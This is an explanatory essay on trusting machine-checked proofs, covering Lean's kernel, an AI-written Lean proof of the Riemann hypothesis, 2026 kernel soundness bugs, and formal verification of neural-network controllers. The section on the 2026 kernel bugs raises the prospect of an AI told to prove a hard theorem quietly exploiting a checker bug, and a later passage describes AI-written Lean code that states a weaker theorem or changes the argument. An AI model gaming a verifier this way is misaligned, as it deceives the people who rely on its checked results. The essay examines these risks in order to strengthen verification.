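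Still, a mistake in a proof is at a particular step, where a reader can find it and an author can often repair it, whereas a composite number that passes a probabilistic primality test by bad luck leaves no faulty step to find. This advantage depends on people reading the proof, which is very hard when the proof is long. Twelve referees spent four years on Thomas Hales's 300-page proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres. At ten seconds a line and eight hours a day, one person would need about 16 years to read the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof.

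### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof that a person or another program has written in a formal language. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 work-years, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). AI now does most of that work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its system had written a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

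Most mathematicians who do this use Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. A Lean development starts from definitions, many of them in Mathlib, a shared library with over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems. The statement of a theorem is also code, written using those definitions. Buzzard shows how this can go wrong with a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, even though it has no proof.

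In Lean, a proof is a term, which is a kind of program, and the statement it proves is the term's type, which describes what the program must produce. A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. So a function that takes a pair and swaps its halves proves "if A and B, then B and A". The kernel, a small part of Lean, works out the type of each term and compares it with the statement.

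People rarely write these terms by hand. They use search programs or language models to construct them, and neither has to be reliable. De Moura (2026) insists in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel must reject a bad term without relying on whatever built it.

Some mathematicians worry about the logic as well as the software, since Lean uses type theory and they learned set theory. Hales responds by citing a 1997 result by Benjamin Werner, which shows how to translate between the two if the set theory includes some inaccessible cardinals (infinite sets so large that the usual axioms, ZFC, cannot prove they exist). Lorenzo Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, establish an exact equivalence for a large class of statements. A formula of second-order arithmetic, which covers whole numbers and sets of them, has a proof in Lean if and only if it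 has one in ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. The Riemann hypothesis can be written as such a formula, so anyone who trusts those axioms has no separate reason to distrust Lean's logic about it.

### Checking the Riemann proof

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found his proof with the company's model Claude and released it as 175,187 Lean files without a readable paper. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages. In a certificate issued the day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities answered four questions that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had posted eight days earlier in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the blog Xena.

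Buzzard asks whether the Lean statement matches the informal one. Alpöge used the definition already in Mathlib, which in ordinary notation says that for every complex number $s$,

$$\zeta(s) = 0,\quad s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \dots\},\quad s \ne 1 \;\Longrightarrow\; \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac12.$$

The negative even integers are the trivial zeros. The zeta function has no value at $s = 1$, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so the definition excludes that point. Experts in Lean and in number theory had checked this text before anyone had a proof to defend. Mathlib also contains proofs of standard facts about its zeta function, and those proofs would probably have failed if the function had been defined incorrectly.

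He also asks whether the code compiles, which can be hard to check. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's Fermat proof, his own machine ran out of memory, and he made no claims about the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory. For the Riemann proof, dozens of people reported compiling it within a day, and their machines all produced the same exported proof file. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who logged his checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), also confirmed that the copy of Mathlib the proof used was byte-for-byte identical to the official one.

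Lean code that compiles may not prove what it appears to. Lean files can introduce their own notation and run their own programs during compilation, so a familiar-looking theorem may rest on altered definitions. The tool Comparator guards against this. Someone other than the author writes a short challenge file with the statement but no proof, importing only trusted libraries. According to the documentation on ecosyste.ms, Comparator then builds the challenge and the submitted solution in isolation, checks that everything the statement depends on is the same in both, and checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms. Comparator and a second, independent tool both confirmed that Alpöge had proved Mathlib's statement. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

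That leaves the possibility that the proof exploits a bug in the kernel. The main defence is to export the finished proof as inert data, about 62 GB of it here, and run it through kernels that different people have written in different programming languages. Sutherland's log for 20 November records these verdicts:

| Checker | What it is | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's own kernel | official kernel, run file by file | accepted all 175,187 files |
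| nanoda | independent kernel in Rust | accepted the export in 28 minutes |
| lean4lean | kernel in Lean, modelled on the official one | accepted all files, five of them only after he raised a step limit |
| con-leche, newest version | kernel with a soundness proof | accepted the export in just over 3 minutes |
| con-leche and con-ron, as shipped with Lean | kernels with soundness proofs | declined to judge, because they did not support one type of definition |

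The communities' statement a day later lists con-ron among the checkers that had examined the proof.

### Checkers with soundness proofs

*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a proof checker that Claude wrote in Lean and proved sound under close supervision by Joachim Breitner of the Lean organisation. The soundness proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so if the set theory is consistent, con-leche cannot accept a proof of a contradiction. This rules out programming mistakes in the checker's source code, but the compiler that turns the source into a running program could still have bugs. Because Lean's compiler and Rust's are unlikely to share a bug, Breitner had AI translate con-leche into Rust, under the name con-ron, and used another tool to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm.

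This is partly circular. Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is sound, so a bug in that kernel could have let a bad soundness proof through. Claude also wrote both con-leche and the Riemann proof, so the two are less independent than would be ideal. But a false theorem could get past con-leche this way only if con-leche had an exploitable bug that its soundness proof had wrongly excluded. To go undetected, the same export would also have to pass nanoda, which has a different author and design. The probability of both happening is hard to estimate, but it must be very small.

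A shortened version of the proof provided a further check. Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted it on 25 November at about 76,000 lines, and Rubinstein found that all six kernels he ran accepted it. It reworks the first proof, so it doesn't count as a second one, but it makes an accidental or hidden exploit less likely, since a trick that depended on exact details of the original code would probably not have survived so much cutting.

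### The kernel bugs of 2026

The precautions were elaborate because Lean's kernel had failed four months earlier. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. (The conjecture is that repeatedly halving a number when it is even, and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd, always leads to 1.) Lean accepted the disproof. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False", from which every other statement follows.

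The fault was in how the kernel handled types that occur inside other types, such as a tree whose branches form a list of trees. The kernel translates such a type into a simpler one. The translation dropped any parameter that played no part in how members of the type are built, so an author could put nonsense in that position and the kernel would never check it. De Moura stresses that this was a mistake in the program and not in Lean's logic, and his team had a fix ready an hour after the report.

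More worryingly, a week-old version of nanoda also accepted the disproof. It checked the expression that the official kernel skipped, but wrongly accepted it because of an unrelated bug. lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for such types is a port of the official code. The number of kernels that accept a proof is therefore weak evidence by itself. An attacker can write one proof that exploits separate bugs in two kernels, and a kernel with a copied design adds hardly any evidence, just as a second test campaign run in the same simulator adds hardly any.

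Patrick Hulin found another bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers fixed it on 22 July, as Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) records. The August release notes, Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026), list five definite soundness bugs, two of which affected people who relied on Comparator without an outside kernel. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner recalls that the old arrangement of several kernels had worked for years with very few such bugs. Then AI models became very good at finding them, and people began to wonder whether an AI told to prove something hard might quietly look for a kernel bug instead. He has not seen one do so unless explicitly asked to. Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* nonetheless puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the same category as deliberately misleading ones.

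These episodes suggest that Hamami's process of checking and correcting now applies to the kernel. Correcting the kernel is more useful than correcting a step in one paper, because a repaired kernel can recheck every old proof. The developers have also added Kumar's exploit to the tests for other kernels.

### When the code states a different theorem

A proof checker's kernel cannot detect that someone has proved the wrong theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard found that for about 38 of those, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard has no reason to think the results wrong. But a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside that paper could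 easily have concluded that the proof of the conjecture had been checked.

Statements can also be too long to check thoroughly. A recent Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, by the company Axiom, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. These include definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 groups that belong to none of the infinite families, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked those definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. The proof is decent inductive evidence against errors that would make the theorem false, such as a group missing from the list, because a false theorem could not have been proved. It offers little protection against errors that weaken the theorem, since the result would still be provable.

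A written proof may differ from its Lean version even when both reach the same theorem. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION*, argue that this happened with OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. An AI told only to produce code that Lean accepts can change the argument. The Lean check still supports the theorem if its Lean statement is right, but it does not support the written argument. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. Because that result concerns all possible texts, an expert can still compare one short statement with its translation. The problem of mistranslation did not arise for the Riemann hypothesis because there was no written proof to translate.

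### Certainty without an explanation

Once a machine has checked a proof millions of lines long, there is little reason to worry that one of its steps is invalid. The remaining doubts concern the statement and the checker, which people can examine because both are much smaller than the proof. The reasons for trusting them are largely inductive: experts have read the definition, known theorems come out right, and kernels with different designs agree. If a proof of the Riemann hypothesis were checked this way, confidence in the hypothesis would rest on convergent evidence that a deductive proof exists. That evidence would be far stronger than the evidence from the trillions of zeros already checked, because it would bear on every zero.

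The 17 million lines of code in the AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis do not tell anyone why the hypothesis is true. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that proofs justify mathematical beliefs because mathematicians can share and understand them, and so need not take anybody's word. On that view, the code falls short of what a proof is for. "Empty" seems too strong, because mathematicians can already use the theorem as a premise, and anyone with about 50 GB of memory can rerun con-leche in minutes instead of trusting Alpöge. Mathematicians do still have to rely on software that few of them have read.

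The loss of understanding may be temporary. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts unpacked AI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that rules out zeros in part of the region where they might lie. For the full hypothesis, Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the theorem to thirteen intermediate claims, none of which it proves outright. A certifier could accept a machine-checked theorem about a controller without such a guide, but if the design changed, she would need the whole proof redone to find out whether the property still held.

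## Formal proofs about learned controllers

Theorems about learned controllers are plainer than theorems of number theory. Most claim that nothing bad ever happens, and their proofs are searches that a program carries out, often over millions of small cases. In the notation of the cruise-control example, a typical claim is

$$x_t \in S \ \text{ for all } t, \quad \text{if } x_0 \in X_0,\ \ x_{t+1} = f(x_t, \pi(x_t), w_t)\ \text{ and every } w_t \in W.$$

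Here $X_0$ is a set of starting states, $W$ a set of possible disturbances and $S$ the set of safe states. A successful proof covers every starting state in $X_0$, including those that no tester would think of, and every sequence of disturbances in $W$, but only for the plant model $f$ and the network $\pi$. It does not cover a gust stronger than $W$ allows, or the same network after more training. It also does not show that the real car behaves like $f$.

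Many published proofs establish only that whenever the network's input lies in one set, its output lies in another. Engineers call this an open-loop property because it doesn't involve the plant. Open-loop properties are easier to prove, and most tools handle only these, so much of the work is in using them to prove a claim about the closed loop.

### A controller small enough to check by hand

Take a plant whose state is a single number, with $x' = 1.1x + u$, where $x'$ is the next state. With no command ($u = 0$), the state drifts away from zero by 10% per step. A network with two units computes the command:

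$$u = -\mathrm{ReLU}(0.6x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-0.6x), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z).$$

A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. The claim to prove is that if the current state satisfies $|x| \le 1$, the next state satisfies $|x'| \le 1$. If this holds for every such $x$, then by induction a state that starts between $-1$ and 1 never leaves that range. Engineers call such a range an invariant set.

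The simplest method is interval arithmetic. Let $x$ lie in $[0, 1]$ (the negative half is a mirror image). Then $1.1x$ lies in $[0, 1.1]$, the first unit outputs something in $[0, 0.6]$ and the second outputs 0. So $u$ lies in $[-0.6, 0]$, and adding the bounds gives $x'$ in $[-0.6, 1.1]$. The claim is true, but this does not prove it, because the upper bound of 1.1 combines the plant's behaviour at $x = 1$ with the network's output at $x = 0$, and those cannot occur together.

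Splitting the range at 0.5 reduces the mismatch:

$$x \in [0, 0.5]:\ \ x' \in [0, 0.55] + [-0.3, 0] = [-0.3, 0.55],$$
$$x \in [0.5, 1]:\ \ x' \in [0.55, 1.1] + [-0.6, -0.3] = [-0.05, 0.8].$$

Both results lie within $[-1, 1]$, which proves the claim. Inspecting the network gives a stronger result that the interval proof does not need. The network's output is $-0.6x$ on both sides of zero, so the exact loop is $x' = 0.5x$ and the state halves at every step.

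The bounds also determine how much disturbance the proof tolerates. If the plant is $x' = 1.1x + u + w$, the computed maximum of 0.8 means the proof holds for any $w$ between $-0.2$ and 0.2, while the real limit is 0.5. Smaller pieces bring the proof closer to that limit. With pieces of width $d$, the largest upper bound is $0.5 + 0.6d$, so ten pieces allow disturbances up to 0.44. Ten pieces take little computation for one input, but cutting each of five inputs into ten makes 100,000 boxes.

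### Splitting on ReLU units

Another approach is to split the problem into cases by whether each ReLU is active (its input is at least zero and passes through) or inactive (its input is at most zero and it outputs zero). Once every unit's mode is fixed, the network is a linear function, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, can determine whether any input in that case violates the property. For the example, one searches for an $x$ in $[-1, 1]$ with $x' > 1$. If the first unit is active, then $x \ge 0$ and $x' = 0.5x$, which is at most 0.5. If it is inactive, then $x \le 0$ and $x'$ is at most 0, so no such $x$ exists in either case.

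With $n$ units there can be $2^n$ cases, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for 300 units. This difficulty seems unavoidable in the worst case, because the problem is NP-complete, like 3-SAT. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems made of 3-SAT formulas rewritten as networks.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoids most of the splits in practice. Its algorithm treats the input and output of each unit as separate variables and lets them temporarily violate the ReLU rule. It first finds values that satisfy the linear equations, then repeatedly picks a unit whose output does not match its input and repairs it, though each repair may create a mismatch in another unit. It splits on a unit only after five attempts to repair it. It also tightens the range of each variable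 as it runs, and a unit whose input must be positive within that range needs no split. The researchers often found that after splitting on about a tenth of the units, all the others were settled. Marabou, a 2019 successor from several of the same people, accepts only linear conditions on inputs and outputs, a restriction that matters for the braking distances discussed later.

Their test case, ACAS Xu, became the standard one. It is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and its original design used a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which is large for certified avionics. Its developers trained 45 small networks to replace the table, and together they take up less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five numbers as input: the distance to the intruding aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five advisories: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn left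 or right.

Reluplex proved two properties for 42 of the networks, each stating that the network never advises "clear of conflict" in certain situations with the intruder straight ahead. The proofs took about eight hours in total for one property and three and a half for the other. Another property requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a threshold when the intruder is distant and much slower (low scores are good). Reluplex proved this for 41 networks in about 110 hours and ran out of time on the other four.

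A related property, that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scored option for such an intruder, was false for 35 networks. The team later decided that this was acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory. They changed their minds about the specification and left the networks as they were. This may be reasonable, but it relies on a judgement about what the system should do, which a verifier cannot make.

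### Propagating bounds

Interval arithmetic failed on the example because it forgot that the plant and the network respond to the same $x$. Linear bound propagation keeps track of this. Instead of two numbers, it carries two linear functions of the input through the network, one always below the true value and one always above it. For a ReLU whose input $z$ can range from $l < 0$ to $h > 0$, it uses

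$$\lambda z \ \le\ \mathrm{ReLU}(z)\ \le\ \frac{h\,(z - l)}{h - l}, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

In the example, take all of $[-1, 1]$ at once. Both units have inputs between $-0.6$ and 0.6, so the upper line is $0.5z + 0.3$. With $\lambda = 1$ for the lower line,

$$x' \le 1.1x - 0.6x + (-0.3x + 0.3) = 0.2x + 0.3 \le 0.5.$$

One pass without splitting gives the exact maximum. With $\lambda = 0$, the same calculation gives $0.8x + 0.3$, which reaches 1.1, too high to prove the property. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a program can search for better slopes without risking a false proof. The verifier α,β-CROWN searches by gradient ascent.

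If the bounds are still too loose, the verifier branches. It cuts the input box in two, or assumes a mode for one unit, and computes new bounds for each part. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), this scales so well because a graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of parts at once and discard those that are already safe. The paper also applies the method beyond the network, to any function built from simple operations, so the user can put the plant, the controller and a safety condition into one formula $F$ and have the verifier check that $F(x) > 0$ throughout a box.

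Ladner and colleagues' 2026 competition results show how far this has come. Its ACAS Xu set has 186 problems, each with a limit of 116 seconds. Three tools solved every one of them, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. For the first 45 problems on the list, probably the same distant-intruder property that had taken Reluplex days, the tool PyRAT needed less than three seconds each. (It ran on a rented graphics processor, so part of the gain is hardware.)

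### Where the closed loop can go

All of these ACAS Xu results are open-loop. They do not establish that two aircraft stay apart, which is what the system is for.

The direct way to find out is reachability analysis. It starts with a box of states, computes a box that contains every possible next state, and repeats. If a later box fits inside the first one, as in the example after a single split, the result holds for all time. But each box is a little too large, and the excess carries into the next step. With plain intervals and no splitting, the example's box grows by a factor of 1.7 per step. Starting from $[0, 1]$, it is about 200 wide after ten steps, while the true range has shrunk to a thousandth. Verifiers use better shapes than boxes and split them many times, but Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, write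 that the resulting guarantees usually cover only seconds, when a cruise control has to be safe for the whole trip, however long.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from near-collisions, where the two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation. They divided these states into about 1.27 million cells. For each cell, they computed exactly which states could have led there one second earlier, and ran the networks to check whether they would have issued the command that leads there. They repeated this step, going further back in time, until no earlier states remained or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, where an encounter begins. To make this feasible, they rounded the state to a grid before passing it to the networks, so they only had to run the networks on finitely many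 grid points and didn't have to analyze the layers.

Their assumptions all favoured the system: the sensors were perfect, the intruder flew straight at constant speed, and the aircraft obeyed each advisory at once. The search still found an unsafe encounter, usually in less than a minute, and it remained unsafe when they replayed it on the original networks without rounding. In one case, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system turned it back into that path.

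None of this contradicts the 2017 theorems, because a network can satisfy the rule about intruders straight ahead and still choose a turn that ends in a collision a minute later. But a certifier who concluded from the theorems that the aircraft would avoid each other would have been wrong.

The same method could also prove safety under narrower conditions. When Bak and Tran restricted the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, the program checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes and found no possible collision. It did find one between 950 and 1,000 feet per second. The proof applies to the system with rounding, so anyone relying on it also has to install the rounding step. Bak and Tran think a rounded controller might suit certification because it behaves like a large lookup table.

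They also ran 150 million random simulations of encounters in which the vertical separation was shrinking. About seven ended in a near-collision, all with the aircraft flying at 343 feet per second or less, whereas the backward search had found a near-collision at 964 feet per second.

### Lyapunov and barrier functions

A proof for unlimited time does not have to follow the loop step by step. In the 1890s Aleksandr Lyapunov showed that it is enough to find a quantity that always decreases, much as friction drains the energy of a pendulum until it hangs still. For a loop that should settle at a state $x^*$, a Lyapunov function $V$ has to satisfy

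$$V(x^*) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \ \text{ and } \ V(x') < V(x) \ \text{ for all other } x,$$

where $x' = f(x, \pi(x))$. In the worked example $V(x) = x^2$ will do, because $V(x') - V(x) = 0.25x^2 - x^2 = -0.75x^2$.

The inequalities concern a single step, so a verifier can check them over a box of states with the methods above. There are two complications. If the state can leave the box, nothing guarantees that $V$ goes on decreasing, so the theorem really covers a region $\{V(x) < c\}$ that lies wholly inside the box. People call this the certified region of attraction. And close to $x^*$ the decrease itself shrinks to nothing, which leaves no margin for approximate bounds. In one of their examples, Li and colleagues therefore check

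$$V(x') - V(x) + 0.1\,V(x) < 10^{-6}.$$

This implies $V(x') < 0.9\,V(x) + 10^{-6}$, so $V$ falls to about $10^{-5}$ and may then stay there. The proof shows that the state ends up near the target, but not that it converges to the target. This is good enough for most machines, though slightly weaker than the textbook theorem. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) presents a method meant to close this gap.

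If the goal is to stay out of danger and not to settle anywhere, the corresponding tool is a barrier function. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, treat plants in continuous time, $\dot{x} = a(x) + b(x)u$, with commands $u$ from a bounded set $U$. A function $B$ is a control barrier function if every state with $B(x) \ge 0$ is safe and, for all those states,

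$$\nabla B(x)\, a(x) + \sup_{u \in U} \nabla B(x)\, b(x)\, u + \kappa(B(x)) \ \ge\ 0,$$

where $\kappa$ is an increasing function with $\kappa(0) = 0$. The first two terms are the rate at which $B$ changes under the most favourable command. Well inside the region, $B$ may fall. At the edge, where $B = 0$, it may not fall at all, so the state cannot get out.

The inequality establishes that *some* command keeps the state safe at each moment, but a learned controller might choose a different one. To certify a particular network, one has to evaluate the inequality at the network's command $\pi(x)$ instead of taking the supremum.

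Finding $V$ or $B$ by hand is hard for complicated plants, so researchers now usually train a second network to serve as the function. In the usual procedure, described in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025), a learner proposes a controller and a certificate, and a verifier searches for states that violate the conditions. The two alternate until no violation remains or time runs out. The proof doesn't depend on how the learner arrived at its proposal, just as Lean's kernel checks a proof term without relying on whatever wrote it.

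Most recent work tries to reduce the computation that checking requires. For barrier functions in continuous time, the gradient $\nabla B$ is the obstacle because it involves products of uncertain quantities. Vertovec and colleagues derive linear bounds for these products too, and refine them only where they are too loose. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) choose network architectures for which $V(x) > 0$ holds automatically, so that only the decrease remains to be verified. They demonstrate this on an inverted pendulum and a path-tracking system. In *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) train on whole sets of states, using an error measure that reaches zero only if the barrier conditions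 hold everywhere in those sets. Reaching zero error in training therefore also proves the certificate.

Some of this work starts from measurements because the plant's equations are unknown. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) first fits a model to recorded data, then trains and verifies the controller on that model. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) needs far fewer checks in high dimensions if the plant is monotone, which roughly means that a higher starting state never leads to a lower later one. In both cases, a valid proof can still depend on an important inductive premise, either that the recorded data represent the plant or that the plant is monotone.

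### From a proved envelope to a property of the network

Control engineers have already proved many strategies safe without any neural network. VerSAILLE, a method from Teuber and colleagues, reuses those proofs. It begins with a control envelope, a rule that defines which commands are acceptable in each state and leaves the choice among them open.

Suppose a car is closing in on the one ahead at 10 m/s, can brake at 5 m/s², and updates its command once a second. At full braking it needs 10 metres to stop closing in. If it coasts for a second before braking, it needs 20. At a gap of 15 metres, the envelope forbids coasting but permits any braking of about 2.2 m/s² or more, because full braking a second later would still prevent a collision. A network can learn to choose within this range for comfort or fuel economy.

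The method then has four steps:

1. Someone proves, in a logic for systems with both discrete commands and continuous motion, that the cars never collide as long as every command respects the envelope. The proof assistant KeYmaera X checks this. The proof supplies an invariant, which is a condition on gap and speed that holds at the start and after every cycle.
2. A program derives from the envelope a formula that relates the current state to the commands it permits.
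3. A network verifier searches for a state that satisfies the invariant and for which the network's command violates the formula.
4. If a sound verifier finds that no such state exists, the car with the network in control is safe for all time.

The last step is again an induction. If the state satisfies the invariant, the network gives a permitted command. The envelope proof then guarantees that the invariant still holds when the next command is due and that no collision occurs in between. The verifier only has to analyze a single execution of the network, which is an open-loop problem, because the older proof covers the physics.

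Braking distances depend on the square of the speed, but ordinary network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore wrote a second program, Mosaic, which encloses each curved condition between linear pieces and passes the pieces to an existing verifier. It then uses exact arithmetic to discard counterexamples that arise only from the approximation. On their cruise-control networks, Mosaic took between 47 seconds and five minutes to either prove safety or list all the unsafe states.

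They also applied it to networks that advise pilots to climb or descend, each with 270 ReLUs. They assumed an intruder in level flight and excluded "clear of conflict" advisories. There are eight cases, depending on the previous advisory. For "do not climb" and "do not descend", the program proved in about 20 minutes each that the next advisory never leads to an avoidable collision. In the other six cases, it found unsafe advisories and took 3.5 to 5.5 hours per case to map them all, with up to 49,428 separate regions. In one, the network tells the pilot to climb and then to descend, and the aircraft nearly collide six seconds after the second advisory. If the intruder can also climb or descend, even the first two cases have counterexamples.

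The team trained another controller themselves, to steer an airship in wind. It performed very well on average, and they discovered only through verification that it was unsafe in large parts of its range because it failed under certain unlikely gusts. A proof treats every disturbance in $W$ alike, however rare it is. This is an advantage for failures that may happen once in a billion hours, but it can also lead to rejecting a controller because of weather it would never encounter.

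VerSAILLE requires an envelope that has already been proved. Such proofs exist for collision avoidance and car following, but it is hard to see what the envelope would be for a robot hand or a camera-based driving system.

### How large a controller can be verified

VNN-COMP mostly tests open-loop problems, but several of its benchmark sets come from control. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN solved every problem in the sets below.

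| Problem set | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advisories | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 |
| Safety certificates for standard control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 6 | 6 |
| Lyapunov conditions for a drone in two dimensions | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 |
| Image classifier under small changes to a picture | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a proof is. The image classifier is some 500,000 times larger than the drone controller and its certificate, but the classifier's property covers only pictures very close to a given one, where most units probably stay in one mode. A safety certificate has to hold over the whole range of states, where many units change mode. Only two of the thirteen tools proved anything in the drone set. That set also simplifies the plant by replacing the drone's equations with a small neural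 network trained to imitate them, so the 68 proofs are about that network.

People can therefore still verify an entire closed loop only when it is small, with a handful of state variables and a network of perhaps a few thousand parameters. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) notes that earlier guarantees mostly assumed a controller with access to the complete state, and extends them to controllers that must work from partial measurements, as real ones do. According to *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026), exact methods are still difficult to scale to large state spaces and deeper networks. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2026) reports no known earlier work that certified neural controllers for large systems of interacting parts. Some researchers respond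 by checking the certificate during operation, only around the states the system is about to reach.

The verifier itself also has to be trusted. Anyone can check a reported counterexample by running the network on it, but a verdict of "proved" is much harder to check because the competition does not yet require tools to output a proof that another program could check. The organisers describe that as a longer-term goal. Second place went to Vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak produced in two months with an AI coding assistant. The judges found no wrong answers from it, but they can detect a false "proved" only if somebody finds a counterexample.

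The verdicts sometimes disagree. On 50 cruise-control problems, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proved and 16 refuted, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each refuted 17, so at least one problem received both answers. No tool lost points, presumably because the extra counterexample held only up to rounding error, which the rules tolerate. On 200 problems about two small image-recognition networks, a tool that came tenth overall reported all 200 proved, while the overall winner reported 123. The people who set those problems had removed the ones with easily found counterexamples, and they warn that the set may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. The scores alone don't show whether the 200 verdicts reflect a real advance or a bug.

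## How verified systems have failed outside their proofs

Every proof about a controller depends on premises that the proof cannot establish. The verifier has to work correctly, the network has to compute the same outputs on board as it did in the verifier, the surrounding code has to pass it the correct inputs, and the plant and its sensors have to behave like their models. For each of these premises, researchers have found systems in which it was false, sometimes by accident and sometimes by deliberately trying to break it.

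### Verifiers that proved false claims

The 2026 competition left open whether one tool's 200 "proved" verdicts were an advance or a bug. A tester can settle such questions by giving the verifier claims she knows are false. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks to provide such claims. Each network sorts short lists or tiny grids of numbers into two classes, and each claim states that the network's answer stays the same when every input number moves by up to a fixed amount. The team picked certain inputs within that range and trained the network to misclassify them by a very narrow margin and classify all other nearby inputs correctly. They then discarded every planted counterexample that strong search programs could find, which left 206. In the two networks they measured, these inputs lay on average less than a thousandth away from a correctly classified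 point.

Three of the four well-known verifiers tested "proved" some of these false claims. The 2023 version of Marabou "proved" 19 of 20 false claims about two transformer networks. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, in one of their two modes, both "proved" all nine false claims about a network that averages neighbouring inputs. Both tools relied on the same software library, which assumed that the averaging windows always sit edge to edge and computed wrong bounds without warning when they did not. The developers fixed this once they had the test cases. Until then, a user who checked one verifier's result with the other would have gained very little assurance, much as lean4lean added little to Lean's own kernel.

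Marabou's problem had already affected a competition in 2023, when the tool reported every problem in a transformer set as proved and no other tool could refute any of them. The organisers later found the verdicts unsound. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a planted problem set in which every claim is false, so any "proved" verdict probably indicates a bug.

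The competition's scoring gives only modest protection against incorrect verdicts. A correct verdict earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, so a tool gains on average from any kind of answer that is right more than 15 times in 16. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues list 94 incorrect answers from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from the winner, α,β-CROWN. Agate, an unfinished newcomer, had 955. These counts also include violations reported without a counterexample. Those are mostly a nuisance for a certifier, whereas a false "proved" could put an unsafe controller into service.

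### Proofs that a second program can check

Lean checks the proofs that unreliable search programs produce, and some network verifiers now produce checkable proofs too. In the scalar example, where the plant is $x' = 1.1x + u$ and the network's command simplifies to $u = -0.6x$, splitting on the ReLU units ruled out $x' > 1$ in two cases. A checkable proof lists those cases and, for each, a multiplier for a known bound on $x$ that leads to a contradiction (here 0.5 both times). Finding the cases and multipliers can take hours for a real network, but a checker only has to multiply, add and confirm that the cases cover every possibility. Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a case has no solution.

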